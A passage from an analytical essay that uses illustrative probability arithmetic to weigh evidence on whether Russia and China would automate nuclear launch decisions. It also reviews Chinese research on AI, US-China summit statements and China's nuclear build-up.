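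Suppose the option's existence would make Khalin eight times as likely to write what he did. He could be exaggerating, so the ratio isn't higher. Suppose also that he would write the same thing whatever the leaders planned to do with the option, since he was describing equipment.

Now suppose two analysts both think there is an even chance that the option exists. The first thinks that, if it does, there is a one in ten chance that Russia's leaders plan to use it. The second puts that chance at six in ten.

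| Possibility | First analyst, before | First analyst, after | Second analyst, before | Second analyst, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic option | 50% | 11% | 50% | 11% |
| Option exists, but officers would still send the order | 45% | 80% | 20% | 36% |
| Option exists, and leaders plan to switch it on in a crisis | 5% | 9% | 30% | 53% |

The first analyst's new figures come from multiplying by 8 the two rows in which the option exists. The three rows become 50, 360 and 40, which add up to 450, so their shares are 11, 80 and 9 per cent. The second analyst's figures come from the same calculation.

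After reading Khalin, both analysts are 89 per cent sure that the option exists. The first also thinks there is only a 9 per cent chance that Russia plans to use it. She could tell one reporter that Russia's system can almost certainly retaliate automatically, and another that Russia almost certainly doesn't plan to use that option. People who read both articles might think that two experts disagreed.

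In the autumn of 2026, Khodorkovsky stressed that retaliation could now go ahead without a final human decision. Podvig replied that nothing suggested a change in the basic principles of the command system. Both statements can be true, because Khodorkovsky was describing an option and Podvig was mainly describing how the system works in practice. Christensen calls the system Russia's automatic reply to a surprise attack and then describes its automated mode, in which soldiers in the bunker can press a button to launch the missiles.

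Separating the claims also explains why Podvig was unimpressed. If he was already 90 per cent sure that the option had existed since the 1980s, a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise his confidence only to about 99 per cent. Someone who had thought it 10 per cent likely would move to 47 per cent, and would understandably regard Khalin's article as news.

The two analysts in the table still disagree, but only about the second claim. Before reading Khalin, the first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Russia would plan to use the option if it had one, and the second thought 60 per cent. Khalin's statement changes neither estimate. It makes both analysts more confident that Russia runs the system that way only because it makes them more confident that the option exists. Further testimony about the equipment therefore couldn't raise the first analyst's confidence that Russia runs the system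 that way above 10 per cent.

Analysts could agree on all of these probabilities and still disagree about the danger. Podvig's view that the two modes differ little at a reserve command post depends on how often an officer there would refuse to turn the key. If the conditions for launch were met by mistake and officers refused half the time, an automatic mode would double the chance of a mistaken launch. If they refused only one time in twenty, it would raise that chance by about 5 per cent.

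## Why do Chinese writings and official statements support opposite forecasts?

China has no counterpart to Khalin, so analysts infer its intentions from its researchers' published work, much of it about the United States, and from its leaders' summit agreements. More evidence of both kinds appeared in November 2026, and each kind can support a forecast of restraint or of automation.

### The New York Times review

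On 23 November The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military. Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, also interviewed experts and former American officials. According to Stanciuc, the review mainly found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help US forces find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for those missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

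Other studies examine how AI could help China's own hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles get past an enemy's defences, according to Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*. In 2026, two military institutes also published an analysis of the risk that AI will amplify false data.

In the review's most striking claim, two Academy of Military Science researchers forecast that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The forecast does not describe a system that Washington has or that Beijing wants.

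It is also unclear which steps the 90 seconds would cover. During the false alarm of June 1980, the Pentagon took 14 minutes just to convene its first emergency conference, so faster software alone would not be enough. American policy would also be an obstacle, since the head of US Strategic Command said in August 2024 that his forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations (The Washington Times, 2024).

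Noude points out that the review reports fears and forecasts and contains no official statement from Beijing. The review also doesn't show that AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

### What would China do about a 90-second decision?

Someone who expects restraint can read the claim as a warning. If Chinese researchers think it is dangerous for Americans to decide in 90 seconds, they have reason to think it is dangerous for China too. But the claim includes no recommendation, and militaries often copy capabilities they fear in their rivals.

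Faster American decisions give China only a weak reason to match American speed, though analysts who expect competitive pressure to prevail may find it convincing. Chinese leaders would not have much less time to respond, because their time starts when their satellites detect a launch, after the Americans have decided. A long-range missile would still take about half an hour to arrive. China would lose time only if it had hoped to notice American preparations beforehand.

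A quicker American decision is a greater threat to mobile launchers. Suppose American sensors spot a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and then lose it. If Washington takes 30 minutes to decide and its missile flies for another 30, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was last seen. If Washington decides in 90 seconds, the radius falls to 21 kilometres and the area shrinks by nearly three-quarters. The Americans would still have a large area to search. AI that could keep the launcher in sight would help them much more than a fast decision, which may be why so much of the Chinese writing is about detection and tracking.

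The natural response to that threat is to have more missiles and make them harder to find. Suppose the United States got better at finding Chinese missiles, and the share of Chinese warheads that would survive a first strike fell from 10 to 5 per cent. China would keep 31 of its roughly 620 warheads instead of 62, and would need about 1,240 to get back to 62. Some Chinese authors make a similar argument. A March 2025 paper from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, cited by Jamestown, predicts that American use of AI in nuclear command will lead China to make its forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. The New York Times suggests that this fear could also make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal.

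An automatic launch order would do little about this problem. It guarantees that an order goes out if the leaders are dead, but it cannot save a missile the enemy has already destroyed. To use its missiles before losing them, China would have to launch on warning, with or without a person giving the order. The fear of losing missiles therefore supports adding launchers or speeding up warning more than it supports removing people from the decision. A fear of losing the leadership would be a better argument for an automatic mode, but that fear is less prominent in the accounts of the review.

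### Chinese authors on the dangers of AI

Some Chinese authors warn directly against putting AI into nuclear command. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, wrote in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that it would increase the risk of escalation. The dangers he described included miscalculation, weaknesses in the systems and unintended escalation.

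Alex Lewis Richter, who surveys this literature for Jamestown, finds more specific worries elsewhere:

- **Poisoned data:** An article in the PLA Daily in 2021 warned that an enemy who knows how a program weighs information could deliberately hide or reveal things to mislead it.
- **Deepfakes:** An enemy could leak fake video or audio of senior leaders to another country's intelligence service.
- **Cyberattacks:** Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology thought that AI-enabled attacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that the victim would not know who was responsible. They expected the pressure to use nuclear weapons to be greatest in a country that launches on warning.

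The last warning would also apply to China if the Pentagon is right that China is building a launch-on-warning capability. It could be meant as a caution to the Chinese government, or just as a description of a US weakness.

Other Chinese authors see benefits. A 2021 article in the Journal of Intelligence argued that AI could screen large volumes of warning data, separate false alarms from real ones and give leaders more time. It also raised the possibility of software that would suggest responses to a nuclear threat. Chinese authors also disagree about the American threat. A 2020 article expressed doubt that drones with conventional warheads could destroy hardened silos or find launchers hidden in mountain caves.

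A selective reader could quote this literature in support of almost any forecast. Read as a whole, it fits the warning-stage view best, because its arguments are mostly about how AI would affect detection, assessment and advice. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, similarly told The New York Times that nobody was entrusting launch decisions to AI, but that AI would now shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch.

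Analysts have good reasons not to rely too heavily on these texts. Several date from 2020 and 2021, before today's language models. Zhang Gaosheng's institute belongs to the Foreign Ministry, which doesn't run the missile forces and has an interest in making China look responsible. Richter accepts that China's secrecy about its nuclear plans limits how much anyone can predict. In July 2026, Xi chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI, which shows that he is paying attention to the subject but not how he wants the nuclear forces to use it.

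### What China put in writing

China's official record is short, and much of what people cite from it is one side's account of a conversation.

| Date | Agreed or published in writing | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control; China does not join | |
| May 2024 | No joint text from the Geneva talks on AI | An American official says China rejected the US position |
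| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Xi calls for AI to stay "always under human control" |
| November 2026 | A Chinese, Russian and American declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks | The US Treasury secretary says Trump and Xi want humans involved in military decisions |

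In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three Western governments promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. The United States then wanted other countries to make the same promise. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council said China had rejected the American position that autonomous systems should not be near any launch decision.

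Five months later, at a summit in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so it is firmer than a remark to reporters. But Mennesson and Harjani note that it is a political declaration, not a binding treaty. It is also narrower than the 2022 text because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision, so China could keep to it even if everything Xi knew about an attack came from software.

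No official talks followed the agreement, according to Noude. China's action plan on AI governance, published in July 2025, doesn't mention military uses, and the American AI plan of the same month doesn't discuss nuclear command. But in September 2026, American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) says the experts' dialogue helps inform official discussions.

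The leaders met several times in 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, China published a list of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but no commitment on military or nuclear AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could help with a false alarm, whether or not AI had caused it.

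At the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, so Russia, which has made no pledge of its own on human control, could sign it without making one.

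The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The previous day's declaration contains no such agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean a president who gives the order or a technician who turned the system on the week before.

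### Did the refusal in Geneva reveal a plan?

Bill Gertz reported Chhabra's account in The Washington Times in June 2024. That August, the newspaper wrote that China's refusal was raising concerns about a possible automated response system that could fire missiles if a first strike killed the Communist Party's leaders. It did not name anyone who held these concerns.

Gordon Chang inferred from the refusal that China would use AI to control launches. But he also quotes Richard Fisher, an American analyst of the Chinese military, who explains the refusal differently. Fisher says the Party advocates nuclear arms control only for other countries and wants nuclear superiority for itself. A government with those aims would reject American limits whether or not it planned an automatic system, so Fisher's explanation weakens Chang's inference.

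Another explanation is that China distrusts limits drafted in Washington and prefers its own proposals. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in July 2024, two months after Geneva, it formally proposed that the five main nuclear powers make the same promise to one another. From Beijing's point of view, the United States was asking China to promise that a human would order any Chinese retaliation, while refusing to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Stefanovich has made a similar complaint from the Russian side.

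China has also withheld arms control talks over other disputes. It met with the United States to discuss arms control in November 2023 but then chose not to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Chinese officials gave a separate reason for avoiding the subject of AI, saying that even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence. They could be hiding an automatic system, but the same reason would apply equally to an ordinary command system whose weaknesses China wanted to hide.

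The odds arithmetic used for the Russian bunker can show how much the forecasts depend on these explanations. In an example with invented numbers, two analysts both start with a 10 per cent chance that China is planning an automatic launch system. They then estimate how likely each Chinese act would be with and without such a plan.

| Act | First analyst: plan / no plan | Ratio | Second analyst: plan / no plan | Ratio |
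|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the US position in May 2024 | 90% / 30% | 3.0 | 80% / 60% | 1.3 |
| Agrees to the November 2024 statement | 60% / 70% | 0.9 | 40% / 70% | 0.6 |
| Makes no new written pledge on nuclear AI in 2026 | 90% / 60% | 1.5 | 90% / 75% | 1.2 |
| **All three** | | **3.9** | | **0.9** |

The two analysts started with the same estimate and looked at the same events, but the first ended at 30 per cent and the second at 9 per cent.

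Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how the analysts interpret China's refusal to accept the American position. The first analyst thinks a government with no plan would probably have accepted it, which is hard to defend given how often China has refused to discuss its nuclear forces for other reasons. The second analyst may give too much weight to the 2024 statement. Xi gave up little by making it, nobody can check it, and its wording is open to interpretation. If she used the first analyst's figures for the statement and kept her own for the rest, her forecast would be about 13 per cent.

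Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the acts are independent evidence. They aren't entirely, because a government that dislikes American drafts in May will probably still dislike them in November. The absence of a new pledge in 2026 is even weaker evidence about China, because Washington also had to agree to any joint text. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked both countries to keep the technology under human control. Xi was talking about AI in general, but his remark fits poorly with the idea that Beijing objects to human control as such.

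The change between May and November 2024 is perhaps the most informative part of the record. China rejected a principle when the Americans presented it as their own policy for others to sign, then accepted a narrower version in a joint statement in which the two leaders spoke as equals. Distrust of American drafting explains this well, as does a wish to keep AI in warning and decision support, which the narrower text allows. A secret plan for automatic launch is also consistent with the change but explains it less well.

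### Is the nuclear build-up a sign of something larger?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has more than twice as many. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos in three desert fields. Some officials and analysts in Washington call this a "strategic breakout" from minimum deterrence, China's long-standing policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate. They suspect that Beijing wants parity with the United States, the ability to coerce its neighbours, or a force for limited nuclear war.

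Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, offers a different reading based on Chinese-language sources. Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing the material for them. That force could barely have retaliated against the United States, which was then almost an ally. In the years after 2011, China's leaders began to see the United States as the main threat, so the existing force was no longer enough. On this account, the build-up is driven mainly by fear that American precision weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate.

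The timing of China's nuclear build-up affects how to interpret the studies that The New York Times reviewed. Hui Zhang finds that China's leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, several years before most of the Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons that analysts now cite. Fear of American AI therefore can't have started the build-up. That fear might be a reason to continue or enlarge the build-up, or a new argument for what the military was already doing.

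Hui Zhang's argument is about warheads and missiles, so its implications for automation have to be inferred. If China mainly wants to be sure of retaliating, a larger force should gradually make its leaders more secure and less tempted by an automatic system. The silos complicate this inference because they make most sense if their missiles launch before an attack lands. Fear of being unable to retaliate could therefore lead China to use more AI in early warning, even while the larger force weakened the case for automatic launch.

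The breakout reading doesn't clearly imply automatic launch either. Leaders fighting a limited nuclear war need to be able to choose targets, pause and negotiate, and an automatic response would remove those choices. Parity would leave China with more surviving weapons and less need for a guarantee of retaliation. Coercion is the exception, since the British experiments suggest that an automatic threat can sometimes frighten people more than an ordinary one. But China would have to tell the countries it wanted to coerce that such a system existed, and so far its officials have refused even to discuss the subject.
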